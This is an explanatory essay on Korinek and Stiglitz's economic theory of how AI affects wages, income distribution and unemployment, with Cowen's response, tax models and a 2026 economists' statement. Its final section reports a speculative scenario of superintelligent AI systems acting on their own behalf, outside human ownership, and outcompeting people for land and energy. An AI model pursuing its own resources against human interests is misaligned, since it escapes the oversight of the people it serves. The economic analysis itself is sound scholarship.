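# Korinek and Stiglitz on Artificial Intelligence, Income Distribution and Unemployment

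## The chapter and its central question: when does new technology benefit everyone?

*Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment* (2017), by Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, is a work of economic theory about who gains and who loses when technology does work that people used to do. They wrote it for a conference on the economics of artificial intelligence that the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) held on September 13 and 14, 2017. The University of Chicago Press published the conference volume, *The Economics of Artificial Intelligence: An Agenda*, edited by Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb, in May 2019, with the chapter on pages 349 to 390. Quotations from the chapter follow the December 2017 draft, which is free on the NBER's website.

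Korinek, then at Johns Hopkins University, worked on financial crises early on and turned to AI in 2015, according to *One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously* (Cole, 2026). Korinek is now a professor at the University of Virginia, on leave to head research on transformative AI at the AI company Anthropic. Stiglitz, of Columbia University, shared the 2001 Nobel prize in economics for work on markets in which some people know more than others. Both had already studied how price changes can do real damage when people cannot insure against them, Stiglitz in a 1986 paper with Bruce Greenwald and Korinek in work with Eduardo Dávila on financial markets. Much of the chapter applies that idea to machines.

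Earlier waves of automation took over physical labor and then routine data processing, but they left large areas of work that only humans could do, which AI might not. Korinek and Stiglitz take no firm position on how fast AI will advance, but they hold that its main economic problem will be the distribution of income. In their view, it isn't enough for economists to show that everyone could gain from progress; they should also explain how to make that happen. Their results follow from stated assumptions and are not forecasts of what AI will do.

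### The frontier and the basic terms

A Pareto improvement makes at least one person or group better off and none worse off. On a graph with entrepreneurs' well-being on the horizontal axis and workers' well-being on the vertical axis, the utility possibilities frontier shows the highest well-being workers can reach for each level that entrepreneurs have. If a new technology moves the whole curve outward, some points on the new curve lie above and to the right of the economy's old position. Both groups gain at those points, but the economy won't necessarily end up at one of them.

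Whether new technology benefits everyone depends partly on the kind of technology. Following the economist John Hicks, Korinek and Stiglitz call an innovation labor-saving if it lowers the demand for labor at a given wage. The extreme case is worker-replacing progress, in which technology does the same work as people and competes with them directly. Its opposite is worker-enhancing innovation, which raises the demand for human work. The chapter's nearest phrase for this is "intelligence assisting" innovation. Korinek and Stiglitz grant that most AI innovations will complement at least some jobs, but they think AI is more likely to substitute for labor across the economy as a whole.

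Workers can become richer even as the labor share, the fraction of national income paid to them, falls. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an economy produces 100, of which workers get 60 and entrepreneurs 40, and that an innovation raises output to 120. If workers now get 66, their share has dropped from 60 to 55 percent, but they are richer. If they get 50, they are poorer. Korinek, Schindler and Stiglitz (2022), in *Technological Progress and Artificial Intelligence*, call technical change capital-biased when labor's relative share falls and labor-saving when wages fall outright. The chapter is mostly about outright falls in wages.

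### Five cases

Korinek and Stiglitz begin with an ideal world in which people can insure against anything, including future inventions, and can do so "behind the veil of ignorance," before they know whether they will be workers or innovators. They would sign contracts under which the winners from an invention pay the losers, much as premiums from homeowners whose houses never burn pay for the houses that do. When the invention arrives, the frontier moves outward and the contracts pay out, so every group is better off and everyone supports progress.

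No such world exists, but imagining it changes what compensation means. When a machine lowers a worker's wage, the worker suffers a pecuniary externality, a loss that reaches bystanders through changed prices or wages. Economists usually ignore such losses when judging efficiency, because one side loses what another gains. But the losses do matter for efficiency when insurance is missing, because a trade that everyone would have wanted in advance never took place. A government that taxes the winners and pays the losers provides something close to the missing insurance. Korinek and Stiglitz therefore count compensation as a gain in efficiency, while its opponents see it as charity or interference with the market. In their view, those opponents are judging compensation after the invention, when people already know whether they gained or lost.

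No such insurance exists, for several reasons. Workers would have needed to buy it before anyone thought AI likely, perhaps generations ago, because today the danger is real and the premium would be large. There may never have been a good time to buy, since by the time someone can describe AI precisely enough to write it into a contract, its probability is already above zero, and having to pay for cover is itself a loss. Insurers also cannot easily describe inventions that do not exist yet, so a useful policy would have to cover any technological event that lowers wages. The natural sellers are the future winners, but entrepreneurs almost certainly know more than workers about what is coming, which creates adverse selection. Finally, innovators who had signed away all their returns would have little reason to innovate, a problem economists call moral hazard.

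Moral hazard also limits the efficiency argument. If complete insurance would have destroyed the incentive to invent, the ideal contract was never available, and a tax that fully copied it would destroy that incentive too. Korinek and Stiglitz concede that full insurance may be infeasible, but they find it hard to believe that Bill Gates would have innovated or invested much less had he known in advance that the government would take half of any returns above $10 billion. That is plausible for the largest fortunes, though they offer no evidence for it. The example supports substantial compensation paid by huge winners, but not the complete sharing of the ideal world.

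Without the insurance, the frontier still moves outward if all other markets work well and the government can move money between groups at no cost. In the invented economy, the innovation leaves workers with 50 and entrepreneurs with 70, so any transfer to workers between 10 and 30 makes both groups better off than they were at 60 and 40. If no one makes the transfer, workers are right to resist. Korinek and Stiglitz describe Luddism, the movement against textile machinery in England in the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries, as a rational response by people who lost and got too little in return. In a democracy where workers are the majority, farsighted innovators would support redistribution out of self-interest. Giving workers the bare minimum may not be enough. In experiments with the ultimatum game, where one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other can accept or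 leave both with nothing, people often refuse offers they find unfair.

Real transfers are costly because taxes can discourage work and investment. In the same invented economy, workers need 10 to recover their old position, and entrepreneurs can give up at most 30 before they fall below theirs. Compensation therefore works if at least a third of what entrepreneurs give up reaches workers. If less does, fully compensating workers would leave entrepreneurs worse off than before. More generally, the fraction that gets through must be at least the losers' loss divided by the winners' gain. When too little gets through, the new curve on the graph reaches further out for entrepreneurs but passes inside the old curve near the starting point. Korinek and Stiglitz hesitate to call such a change an innovation, and someone concerned enough about inequality would judge that it leaves society worse off.

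Korinek and Stiglitz accept that the first industrial revolution may support the familiar view that the gains from new technology eventually trickle down, even though a whole generation can suffer first. But they link that outcome to public education, which innovators of the time had reason to support because they needed skilled workers. That reason disappears once machines are smart enough. Individual innovators also have little incentive to prevent a backlash, since each contributes only a little to inequality. Many also try to gain market power and avoid taxes.

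Market failures can produce a worse result, in which the frontier moves inward and even costless redistribution cannot leave both groups better off. Korinek and Stiglitz give the example of farm improvements that may have helped to cause the Great Depression. They also cite a result on trade that Stiglitz published with David Newbery in 1984, which applies to a technology that lets two countries ship crops to each other freely. Without trade, a bad harvest raises the local price, which partly makes up for the smaller crop. Trade steadies the price and so removes that protection. Farmers with no other insurance then grow less of the riskier crop, and consumers can lose too, so everyone can end up worse off even though the technology makes more production possible.

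Finally, the theorem that perfectly competitive markets are efficient does not extend to the choice of which technologies to invent, because an innovator's private return generally differs from society's. A privately profitable innovation can therefore move the frontier inward even when other markets work and redistribution is free, which is a reason to consider influencing the direction of innovation.

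### Which case fits AI

An observer can see that some people have gained and others have lost, but not whether the winners could have compensated the losers. Korinek and Stiglitz presume that redistribution costs something and that markets are imperfect, but they think both problems may be small enough for everyone to gain from AI. They say the inward shift caused by market failure does not necessarily apply to AI, and the one caused by badly chosen innovations probably does not apply to most of it. They cannot rule out that redistribution will be too costly.

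Their optimism rests partly on the windfall gains that AI would bring to owners of capital and land, which governments might tax with little loss to the economy, and partly on the fact that institutions can change. A frontier drawn for one set of laws shows only what is possible under those laws. Changing the patent system, the tax code, competition policy or the provision of schooling would produce a different frontier. The relevant frontier is the outer edge of all these curves together, which gives more room for compensation than any one of them. Korinek and Stiglitz add that laws would be unlikely to stay the same through a change as large as AI.

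They also acknowledge that their graph has only two groups, workers and entrepreneurs. Skilled and unskilled workers fare differently, and an entrepreneur who loses out to a rival is worse off too. Clear Pareto improvements are very hard to find if every individual is counted separately. They recommend using groups broad enough to matter for politics or the economy, or groups that a specific policy can reach, with a safety net for individuals who still lose out. This is sensible, but it makes the central claim weaker than it first sounds. Workers can gain as a group while drivers and radiologists lose heavily, and a drivers' union would have the same rational grounds for resistance as the Luddites.

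### Cowen's response

Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, was the paper's discussant at the conference. The published response, *Neglected Open Questions in the Economics of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), follows the paper as chapter 15 of the volume, on pages 391 to 395. In it, Cowen discusses what a graph of workers and entrepreneurs in one country leaves out, and does not dispute the five cases.

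Cowen first argues that automation makes goods cheaper, so even someone who loses a job or wages to a robot gains something as a consumer. Software costs a lot to write but almost nothing to copy. Cheap phones changed parts of African economies, where workers had little to lose from automated phone factories because they had never made phones. If expensive hardware turns out to be the bottleneck for AI, the gains will be spread less equally.

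This addition is fair and fits the framework, because the frontier measures well-being and so already includes lower prices in principle. Lower prices make it more likely that workers gain without a transfer, but they don't help much with things that machines cannot produce more of. Korinek and Stiglitz point out that workers may still lose if richer people bid up the price of land for housing. Cowen also expects land and energy to become the scarce inputs, and suggests giving everyone some land, a birthright grant or shares in a sovereign wealth fund. His remedies are closer to Korinek and Stiglitz's than one might expect, since they raise the idea of giving workers shares in companies.

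Cowen's point about poor countries is a stronger objection. If a factory employs hardly anyone, low wages are no reason to build it abroad, and Africa may never get the chance to industrialize as Japan and South Korea did. The largest shifts in income might then be between countries, and voters are much less willing to pay for redistribution to other countries than within their own.

Korinek and Stiglitz later took up the same problem. Korinek and Stiglitz (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*, warn that whole nations may end up worse off, and they use a small model to show how. The world produces output Y from capital K and labor L according to

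Y = K^α L^(1−α),

where α is the share of income that goes to capital, including skills, and 1−α is the share that goes to raw labor. A developing country owns only labor and sells what that labor makes. Automation raises α. This has two effects on the wage: workers receive a smaller part of output, but output grows. Firms adopt the technology when K/L is above 1, in the model's units, and the wage falls if K/L is also below e^(1/(1−α)). With α at one third, that upper limit is about 4.5. In between lies a range where the new technology is worth adopting but the extra output is too small to make up for the lost share. World output rises and the developing country becomes poorer in absolute terms.

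The result holds for the short run. Over time, higher returns lead people to accumulate more capital, which can raise wages again unless something else, such as land or natural resources, stays scarce. But a country near subsistence may not be able to wait, and it cannot tax winners who live elsewhere. Korinek and colleagues describe transfers across borders as "voluntary and limited," so the world as a whole resembles an extreme case of costly redistribution. Technology may move the frontier outward, but no institution can redistribute the gains between countries.

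Korinek and Stiglitz propose changes in global rules as substitutes for those transfers. Countries could tax digital business within their borders, developing countries could set up a common competition authority, and patents could be weaker in poor countries than in rich ones. Rich countries would have to accept these reforms, and Korinek and Stiglitz acknowledge that powerful countries have usually written the rules in their own favor.

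Cowen doubts that large-scale redistribution would work well even inside one country. He cites Brunei and Qatar, where citizens receive a lot of money from the state and foreigners do much of the work, an arrangement he calls "not so different from relying on robots." Incomes there are high, but it is not obvious to outsiders that people are fulfilled. A government may therefore have to redistribute status as well as cash, and jobs that are too obviously make-work would bring little status. Korinek and Stiglitz partly address this by favoring job subsidies over cash grants if people get meaning from work, although a subsidy cannot guarantee that a job brings respect.

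In the abstract, Cowen adds that "the possibility of corruption may render large-scale redistribution impractical." The body of the response doesn't use the word "corruption", but it explains that when nearly all income passes through politics, whoever controls the source can buy off potential opponents, and the independent middle class that checks governments in the West never forms. Cowen's examples, Brunei and Qatar, are thin evidence for this, because they are only two small oil monarchies and did not become monarchies because they had money to hand out. Cowen anticipates Norway as a counterexample, noting that without oil it would still be about as rich as Sweden or Denmark, while Brunei and Qatar would probably be much poorer. This is a useful test, but rich democracies may not always pass it. They have strong institutions today, as Norway did when it found oil, but if machines ever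 did most of the work, these countries too would be poor without the source of income that the state was sharing out.

Korinek and Stiglitz can reply that tax-and-transfer is only one of many arrangements. They recommend policies that change how the market distributes income, and they argue that public spending, on schools or health care for example, may be more robust to corruption than cash transfers. Less money would then depend on the transfers that Cowen distrusts. But this leaves open who would change the laws. They set aside the politics of AI in a footnote, as beyond their scope and perhaps even harder than the economics, though elsewhere in the chapter they describe rich innovators using their influence to resist redistribution. The frontier may be much further out if it includes every conceivable law than if it includes only those a legislature would pass.

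### The 2026 economists' statement

Stiglitz and Cowen have since signed the same statement, according to the host of a Cato Institute podcast. More than 200 economists and AI researchers, including sixteen Nobel laureates, released it on July 13, 2026. Korinek had organized it with Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal and Tom Cunningham, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026). In the three-paragraph text, printed in full in Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026), the signers write that AI may become "radically more powerful" within ten years and could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. They warn of the risk of large-scale job displacement, see an opportunity for big gains in living standards, and call for "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" to steer AI toward complementing humans.

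They do not mention compensation or who should pay it. Axios attributes the broad agreement to wording that the organizers kept "tight and vague," so the fact that Stiglitz and Cowen both signed is weak evidence that they now agree about redistribution.

John Cochrane, an economist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, objected on the Cato Institute podcast that the signers want intervention without having identified a market failure. Korinek and Stiglitz identify one in their 2017 chapter, which is that workers cannot buy insurance against being replaced. That gives governments a reason to compensate workers afterward, but the signers' statement leaves out compensation. The signers ask for innovation to be steered, which requires a separate argument that innovators, left to themselves, choose the wrong technologies.

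## How machines that replace workers shift income, and what can be taxed

Korinek and Stiglitz describe two ways new technology creates inequality. Innovators earn a surplus on their inventions, and those inventions also change wages and the returns on capital and land for people who had no part in creating them.

### The innovators' surplus

Many people can use an idea at once without using it up, but patents, copyrights and trade secrets let an innovator keep others out and charge for it. Part of that income covers the cost of inventing, and the rest is rent, meaning income beyond what it takes to get the work done. Innovators earn rents when few people have the skills to compete with them, or when the first firm in a market can deter others from entering. A rival would have to spend heavily to develop a competing product, and it knows that the established firm could then cut its price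 to the cost of production, leaving the rival unable to recover what it spent.

If many equally able people can try to innovate, more will enter until the expected reward just covers the cost. A few will still receive very large payoffs while most earn little. One innovator's fortune is therefore not proof that innovators as a group earn more than their costs, though it does add to inequality. Some of the winner's profit may also be money that rivals would otherwise have earned.

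Korinek and Stiglitz suggest taxing rents, enforcing competition law more strictly, changing patent rules and funding more research publicly, with the public keeping the returns. More competition lowers prices, but lower prices mostly benefit people with money to spend. Spending programs paid for by taxes on rents may therefore do more for low-skilled workers who lose from an innovation. Korinek and Stiglitz also argue that, in fairness, society as a whole should share in the surplus because it paid for much of the research that led to AI.

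### What one more machine does to wages

The other channel works through prices. Self-driving cars are likely to lower drivers' wages, for example, while AI has raised the pay of computer scientists. To isolate this effect, Korinek and Stiglitz use a model from a companion project, which Korinek (2018), in *A Synopsis of My Work on AI and the Future of Humanity*, lists as "The Simple Economics of Worker-Replacing Technological Progress." The economy produces output Y according to

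Y = F(K, H + M),

where K is capital, H is human labor and M is machine labor. Adding H and M together means that a machine does exactly the same work as a person. The function F has constant returns to scale, so doubling all the inputs doubles output.

In a competitive market, each unit of labor earns its marginal product F_L, which is the output that one more unit would add. Each unit of capital likewise earns F_K. With constant returns, these payments use up output exactly:

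(H + M)·F_L + K·F_K = Y.

Now add a small unit of machine labor. Output rises by F_L, and the new machine's owner receives F_L. All other changes in income must therefore cancel out:

(H + M)·F_LL + K·F_KL = 0.

The first term is the fall in the pay of existing labor, which is negative because each extra unit of labor adds less output than the one before. The second term is the rise in the income of capital owners, whose capital is now scarcer relative to labor. They gain exactly what existing labor loses. The same holds for any complementary factor, meaning an input that becomes more valuable when there is more labor to work with it, such as land or the skills of workers whom machines cannot replace.

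An invented example shows the sizes involved. Let Y = √(K × L), where L is human and machine labor combined. Human labor stays at 100 units, and the example leaves out the cost of building machines for now.

| | Output | Human workers | Machine owners | Owners of capital or land |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 units of capital, no machines | 100 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| 44 machines arrive | 120 | 41.7 | 18.3 | 60 |
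| Capital then grows to 144 | 144 | 50 | 22 | 72 |
| 100 units of land instead of capital, 300 machines | 200 | 25 | 75 | 100 |

When the 44 machines arrive, capital owners gain 10 and human workers lose 8.3. The other 1.7 comes from machine owners, because each new machine also lowers what the earlier machines earn. If the government takes 8.3 from capital owners and gives it to workers, workers are back at 50 and capital owners have 51.7, more than they started with. Machine owners keep their 18.3. The tax takes only part of the capital owners' windfall gain, the extra income they get from a price change without doing anything to earn it.

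### When capital keeps up and when land runs short

Higher returns encourage people to build more capital. Once capital reaches 144 in the example, there is again one unit of capital for each unit of labor, and human income returns to 50, but that is only 35 percent of output. If capital and total labor both grew to 1,440, output would also be 1,440 and people would still earn 50, or about 3.5 percent of it. Economists call this AK growth. Output is proportional to the stock of things that people can build, so the economy can grow exponentially through saving and building, without further inventions.

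Korinek and Stiglitz define a "singularity point" at which it becomes cost-effective for machines to start fully replacing human labor. They take the name from technologists such as Vernor Vinge and Ray Kurzweil, but their condition is about cost, so a machine could meet it without being smarter than people. Workers might be no worse off in absolute terms, as long as capital adjusts smoothly.

This benign result depends on the cost of machines. Korinek and Stiglitz (2018) point out in *Artificial Intelligence, Worker-Replacing Technological Change and Income Distribution* that a wage can't stay above the cost of using a machine that does the same job. Suppose that a machine costs as much as a unit of capital and lasts as long. With 144 units each of capital and labor, every unit earns 0.50, so investors have no reason to prefer machines to capital or the reverse. If the cost of a machine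 falls to a quarter of that, investors build machines until there are four units of labor, counting machines, for each unit of capital, and the wage drops to 0.25. Adding capital can't restore the wage, because it makes more machines worth building. Workers can therefore lose permanently even if nothing else is scarce.

Even if wages recover, they might do so too late for many workers. In an International Monetary Fund working paper on automation, Berg, Buffie and Zanna find that real wages fall at first and eventually rise, but that the rise can easily take generations to come. Korinek and Stiglitz note that wages could also rise for a while if investors build up capital before the machines arrive, as long as that capital is equally useful afterward.

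The outlook is worse if production needs a non-reproducible factor, an input whose supply cannot be increased. In the last row of the table, land replaces capital. Human income halves to 25 although output doubles, and the supply of land cannot grow to bring wages back up. Each additional machine adds less to output, so growth from accumulating machines eventually stops. Machine owners receive 75, but competition should push this down to the cost of the machines, leaving the surplus to landowners. Korinek and Stiglitz call this the return of scarcity. Scarcity can also hurt workers by raising the price of housing, even if their wages hold up.

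### The path of wages

The machine-labor model assumes that a machine can do everything a worker does. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) instead assume that automation spreads gradually toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can perform all the tasks that humans can. In their model, work consists of many small tasks, and technology automates the least complex ones first. Either capital or people can do the automated tasks, but only people can do the rest.

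Automating one more task has two effects on wages. Output rises because plentiful capital takes over from scarce labor, which pushes wages up. Workers also have to crowd into the remaining tasks, which pushes wages down. If the amount of capital doesn't change, wages rise at first and fall later. Labor earns more than capital only as long as

K/L > Φ/(1 − Φ),

where Φ is the share of tasks that technology has automated. With ten units of capital per worker, labor loses this advantage when Φ reaches 10/11, or about 91 percent. The fall can be abrupt. In one illustration, total wages climb steeply until technology has automated about 80 percent of tasks, and then drop by about 85 percent.

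Korinek and Suh describe a race between automation, which can lower wages, and capital accumulation, which raises them. If some tasks always remain for people, their formula and simulation values imply that wages keep growing as long as technology automates less than 18 percent of the remaining tasks each year. In their business-as-usual simulation, the rate is 1 percent, output grows by about 2 percent a year, and wages rise with it. If full automation takes 20 years, wages rise slightly and then collapse before it is complete. If it takes five years, they collapse after about three. In another simulation, a burst of automation leaves a long tail of harder tasks, and wages collapse but start to recover around the ninth year. The timings depend on the chosen values, but full automation lowers wages to the return on capital no matter how much people save.

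Korinek and Suh also find that scarcity returns. When a fixed factor such as minerals receives 10 percent of income, wages peak after about ten years, even under business as usual, and labor loses its advantage after about 25 years. Automating research could raise wages again by speeding up technological progress, but they expect fixed factors to limit this growth too.

### Taxing land and past capital

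A tax distorts the economy when people respond to it by supplying less. Landowners can't reduce the supply of land, and the owner of an existing factory can't undo the decision to build it. In the land example, the government could take 25 of the landowners' gain of 50, which would fully compensate workers and still leave landowners better off.

Land is the easier case, but Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, caution that taxes on fixed factors such as unimproved land can raise only limited revenue in today's economy. A tax that also fell on buildings would discourage construction. Korinek and Stiglitz's 2018 slides list energy with land as a scarce factor in the long run, but energy supply depends partly on building power plants, so taxing it raises a similar problem.

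Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, expect the gains to go to hardware instead. In their model, AI software grows faster than the computers and robots it runs on, so this hardware becomes the bottleneck and its share of income rises toward 100 percent. They favor spreading the ownership of capital, or paying everyone an income financed by taxes on capital. Their production function doesn't separate land from capital. Korinek and Suh, who do separate fixed factors, think that computing power may earn very high returns until firms have built enough of it. Both could be right, since hardware could receive nearly all income while each unit earned only an ordinary return. But firms would then need most of that income as an incentive to keep building, so taxing it would discourage investment in a way that a land tax doesn't.

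The same problem makes it hard to tax past capital. Korinek and Stiglitz acknowledge that their result depends on the government being able to tell old capital, which earns the windfall, from new capital, which a tax would discourage. Stiglitz (2017), in *AI, Worker-Replacing Technological Change and Income Distribution*, writes that taxes on previously accumulated factors "automatically identify out-of-equilibrium returns." This is too optimistic, because old and new capital earn the same return. In the example, that return rises from 0.50 to 0.60 per unit when the 44 machines arrive. The extra 0.10 is a windfall for someone who already owns a factory, but it also gives others a reason to build the 44 units that bring wages back. Compensating workers takes a tax of 0.083 per unit of old capital. If the government charged this on new capital too, it would remove most of the incentive to build,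 and workers would need compensation for longer.

The gain also has to be unexpected, because investors who think the government will tax away every windfall will build less in advance. This objection to taxing windfalls has grown stronger since 2017, now that companies build data centers specifically for AI with money attracted by the hope of high returns.

Korinek and Lockwood discuss a cash-flow tax, which is meant to tax rents but not the normal return, the return that investors need in order to invest at all. Firms deduct the full cost of an investment immediately but can't deduct interest. The government in effect pays a share of the cost and takes the same share of the proceeds, so an investment that was just worth making still is. However, the government must share losses as well as gains, which is difficult in practice, and a high return may be a reward for a risk that happened to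 pay off rather than a rent.

A constant tax on consumption reaches old capital without the government having to identify it. Korinek and Lockwood explain that it works like a tax on wages combined with a tax on the capital people already have. If the tax adds 25 percent to all prices, someone with 100 in savings can buy goods worth 80 today. If the savings earn 10 percent, they grow to 110 and buy goods worth 88 next year, which is still 10 percent more. The tax takes a fifth of the old wealth without lowering the return on saving. Workers also pay the tax when they spend their wages, so if the revenue were given to them, some of it would only return what they had paid.

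### Patents and a tax on capital

Korinek and Stiglitz also consider what to do if the government can't simply transfer money between innovators and workers. It then needs a second-best policy, one that accepts some loss of efficiency because the ideal remedy is unavailable. In their example, the government chooses the length of patents, z, and a tax, τ, on each unit of capital. Longer patents encourage innovators to produce more machine labor, but they also delay the time when everyone can use an invention cheaply. Workers receive the revenue from the capital tax. With the number of workers set to one, a worker's income is

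I = w + τ·K(τ),

where w is the wage and K(τ) is the capital that remains at that tax rate.

More machines lower the wage, so the government has to raise the tax on capital to compensate workers. But the higher tax shrinks the capital stock, which lowers the wage again. Korinek and Stiglitz conclude that the government can lengthen patents from zero and still compensate workers if the supply of capital doesn't respond too strongly to the tax. In the square-root example, before any machines arrive, a tax of 0.01 on each of the 100 units of capital raises about 1. Each unit of capital that leaves costs workers 0.25 in wages, so the tax helps them only if fewer than about four units leave. A small country whose investors can easily go abroad might well lose more than that.

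Stiglitz acknowledges that the conditions for sharing the benefits of growth are restrictive, and expects the best pace of innovation for workers to be well below the fastest possible. Shorter patents may also achieve little when a product becomes more useful as more people use it, since its inventor can stay dominant after the patent ends. Korinek and Stiglitz propose taxing monopoly profits in that case.

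### The smallest tax that leaves no group worse off

In *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (July 2026), Jackson and Kanik calculate how the tax needed to compensate workers changes as AI improves. In their model, people build AI. Some workers, such as machine learning engineers, become more valuable as AI improves, while others compete with AI and can't earn more than its price. The tax calculation leaves out a third group of workers, such as nurses, whose wages rise in line with output.

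A simple version of the model has equal numbers of engineers and replaceable workers, gives both kinds of work equal weight in the production of goods, and assumes that only engineers build AI. Both groups earn 0.50 when AI first becomes worth using. Once AI is four times as productive, replaceable workers earn 0.25 and engineers earn 1. A 25 percent tax on engineers, transferred to replaceable workers, restores their income to 0.50 and leaves engineers with 0.75, so neither group is worse off than before. Keeping replaceable workers at 0.50 never requires a higher rate. When AI is sixteen times as productive as at the start, they earn only 0.125 before the transfer, but engineers earn 2, so a tax of about 19 percent is enough. Keeping the two groups' incomes equal would take a tax that keeps rising, from 37.5 percent to about 47 percent between the same two points.

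These rates are low partly because Jackson and Kanik assume that people work the same amount whatever the tax. That assumption leaves out the costs of redistribution that worry Korinek and Stiglitz. If engineers worked less or moved abroad because of the tax, the rates would have to be higher.

Jackson and Kanik also examine the case where a single company produces AI. The company holds back production to keep the price up, so replaceable workers lose less but there is also less to share. A tax on its profits can't fully compensate these workers at first, because their losses begin as soon as firms adopt AI, while profits start out very small. In one simulation, profits are large enough only after AI has become about 5.9 times as productive as it was when firms began to use it. Until then, the government would also have to tax the engineers.

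## How technology could cause unemployment, and what is expected now

The wage calculations so far assume that everyone who wants to work finds a job. New technology replaces some jobs, but it also creates income, and people support other jobs when they spend that income. Korinek and Stiglitz therefore reject the claim that automation must destroy employment because the economy has a fixed number of jobs, which economists call the lump-of-labor fallacy. They give two other explanations for technological unemployment, meaning unemployment caused by technical change. Wages may not fall far enough to keep everyone employed, or jobs may disappear faster than workers can find new ones.

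### When wages do not fall enough

If an innovation lowers the demand for labor, employers will keep hiring everyone only if wages fall or capital grows enough to restore demand. But employers may keep wages above the market-clearing level because lower pay would reduce workers' effort or capacity. Such a wage is called an efficiency wage.

One reason is fairness. Stiglitz pointed out in 1969 that large gaps in income can damage morale, and George Akerlof and Janet Yellen developed this into the "fair wage hypothesis" in 1990. A pay cut looks especially unfair when the owners are getting richer and could easily afford a raise, as might happen if AI replaced some workers. Workers might respond by putting in less effort. Korinek and Stiglitz show that this limits how unequally the gains can be divided. Workers and owners can both be better off than before if workers get a share, but otherwise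 the lost effort can outweigh everything the technology adds.

Another reason is that employers can't watch their workers all the time. In a model that Stiglitz published with Carl Shapiro in 1984, the threat of dismissal keeps people working, but it has no force if they can walk into an equally good job the next day. Employers therefore pay more, which reduces hiring, and the resulting unemployment makes losing a job costly. The lowest wage at which people will work properly is

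w = b + e + (e/q)(s/u + r),

where b is income while unemployed, e is what the effort costs the worker, q is the rate at which employers catch shirkers, s is the rate at which jobs end for other reasons, u is the unemployment rate and r is how heavily workers discount the future.

Suppose, with invented monthly figures, that b is 20, e is 10, q is 20 percent, s is 2 percent and r is zero. At 5 percent unemployment, employers have to pay 50. If new machines reduce what a worker is worth to them to 40, they can't just cut the wage to 40, because people would stop making an effort. Unemployment has to rise to 10 percent before a wage of 40 is enough to keep people making an effort. Nothing in the model brings unemployment back down, so it can be permanent.

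In the most extreme case, a worker's output is worth less than the cost of living even when the worker tries hard. If employers paid only what the work was worth, their employees couldn't feed and house themselves, and so couldn't remain productive. Without public support, these workers would be unemployable at any wage an employer could afford. Stiglitz described the same problem in developing countries in 1976.

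Minimum wage laws can also stop wages from falling. Korinek and Stiglitz play this down because modest increases in the United States have had hardly any effect on employment. That evidence comes from a labor market in which most workers' labor was worth more than the minimum. If AI pushed the value of many people's work below the minimum, the same law could eliminate far more jobs.

### When jobs disappear too quickly

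Some unemployment exists even in a healthy economy, because people who leave or lose a job need time to find another. If a share s of workers lose their jobs each month and a share f of the unemployed find one, unemployment settles at

u = s/(s + f).

With a job loss rate (s) of 1 percent and a job finding rate (f) of 24 percent, the unemployment rate is 4 percent. If faster technical change doubles the rate of job loss, unemployment rises to 7.7 percent. It rises just as much if job losses don't change but people take twice as long to find work, perhaps because their skills are obsolete and they have to retrain. Technology could easily increase job losses and lengthen job searches at the same time.

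Korinek and Stiglitz add that markets are bad at moving an economy from one kind of work to another. Workers may be unable to borrow to retrain or relocate, and entrepreneurs may be unable to borrow to start the firms that would hire them. If workers judge whether their pay is fair by what they earned last year, employers may also take a long time to lower wages to the new market level, which can slow the transition further.

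Korinek and Stiglitz's main historical example is the Great Depression. They argue, drawing on a 2012 paper by Stiglitz and others, that rapid progress in agriculture let fewer workers grow all the food people wanted. Crop prices and farm incomes fell, so farmers bought fewer goods from the cities, and urban workers lost their jobs too. Farmworkers needed to move to the cities, but they couldn't pay for the move or the training, and there were few jobs there. By the late 1920s, the long migration from farm to city had reversed. In this account, the Second World War ended the slump partly because government spending, as well as raising demand, moved people to manufacturing centers and trained them for factory work.

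Most accounts of the Depression give a larger role to bank failures, monetary policy and the gold standard than to farm productivity. American farms also lost workers rapidly in the decades after World War II, without mass unemployment. This fits the view that workers can leave a shrinking industry if other employers are hiring, but it makes farm productivity less convincing as the sole cause of the Depression.

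### Jobs and meaning

Korinek and Stiglitz's case for job subsidies over a universal basic income depends on people getting meaning and dignity from work. The shirking example suggests another advantage of subsidies. A subsidy of 10 per worker would let employers pay 50 again, and unemployment would return to 5 percent. A grant of 10 to everyone, employed or not, wouldn't change what a worker loses by being fired, so unemployment would stay at 10 percent.

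Korinek and Stiglitz are not sure that work has this special value. Valuing work this way may be a habit left over from a time when labor was scarce, and they note that most people find meaning in retirement. But retirement is weak evidence about layoffs. Unlike a 40-year-old whose occupation has disappeared, retirees usually stop working at an age when others expect them to, often with a pension.

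### If AI competes for land and energy

Korinek and Stiglitz return to the problem of workers who can't earn a living in the last and most speculative part of the chapter, which considers AI more intelligent than people. In one scenario, rich people use technology to enhance their own intelligence and leave everyone else behind. In the other, AI systems act on their own behalf because humans do not or cannot assert ownership over them. Korinek and Stiglitz think the first scenario might eventually look much like the second.

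Korinek and Stiglitz describe the second scenario as a Malthusian race, after Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that scarce resources limit population. Humans and AI systems both need resources to survive and multiply, but AI gets better at producing things and cheaper to reproduce. If computing power per dollar doubles every two years, the cost of a given amount of computing falls about a thousandfold in twenty years, while people still need roughly as much food and space as before.

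At first, humanity as a whole would benefit from trading with AI, which would mostly use materials that people have little use for, such as silicon. Later, as AI systems multiplied, their demand would raise the price of land and energy until ordinary people could no longer afford enough. The population could then shrink without anyone starving, if many couples decided that they couldn't give children the space and education they wanted.

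Korinek and Stiglitz propose stopping people from selling the land and other scarce resources they start out with, so that rising prices can't drive them out. They expect that people would otherwise be tempted to sell, because AI systems might be more patient and able to earn more from the same resources. The result would be a kind of human "reservation" in an economy run by AI. Because energy gets used up, people would also need a permanent right to a certain amount of it, or an income that rises with its price.

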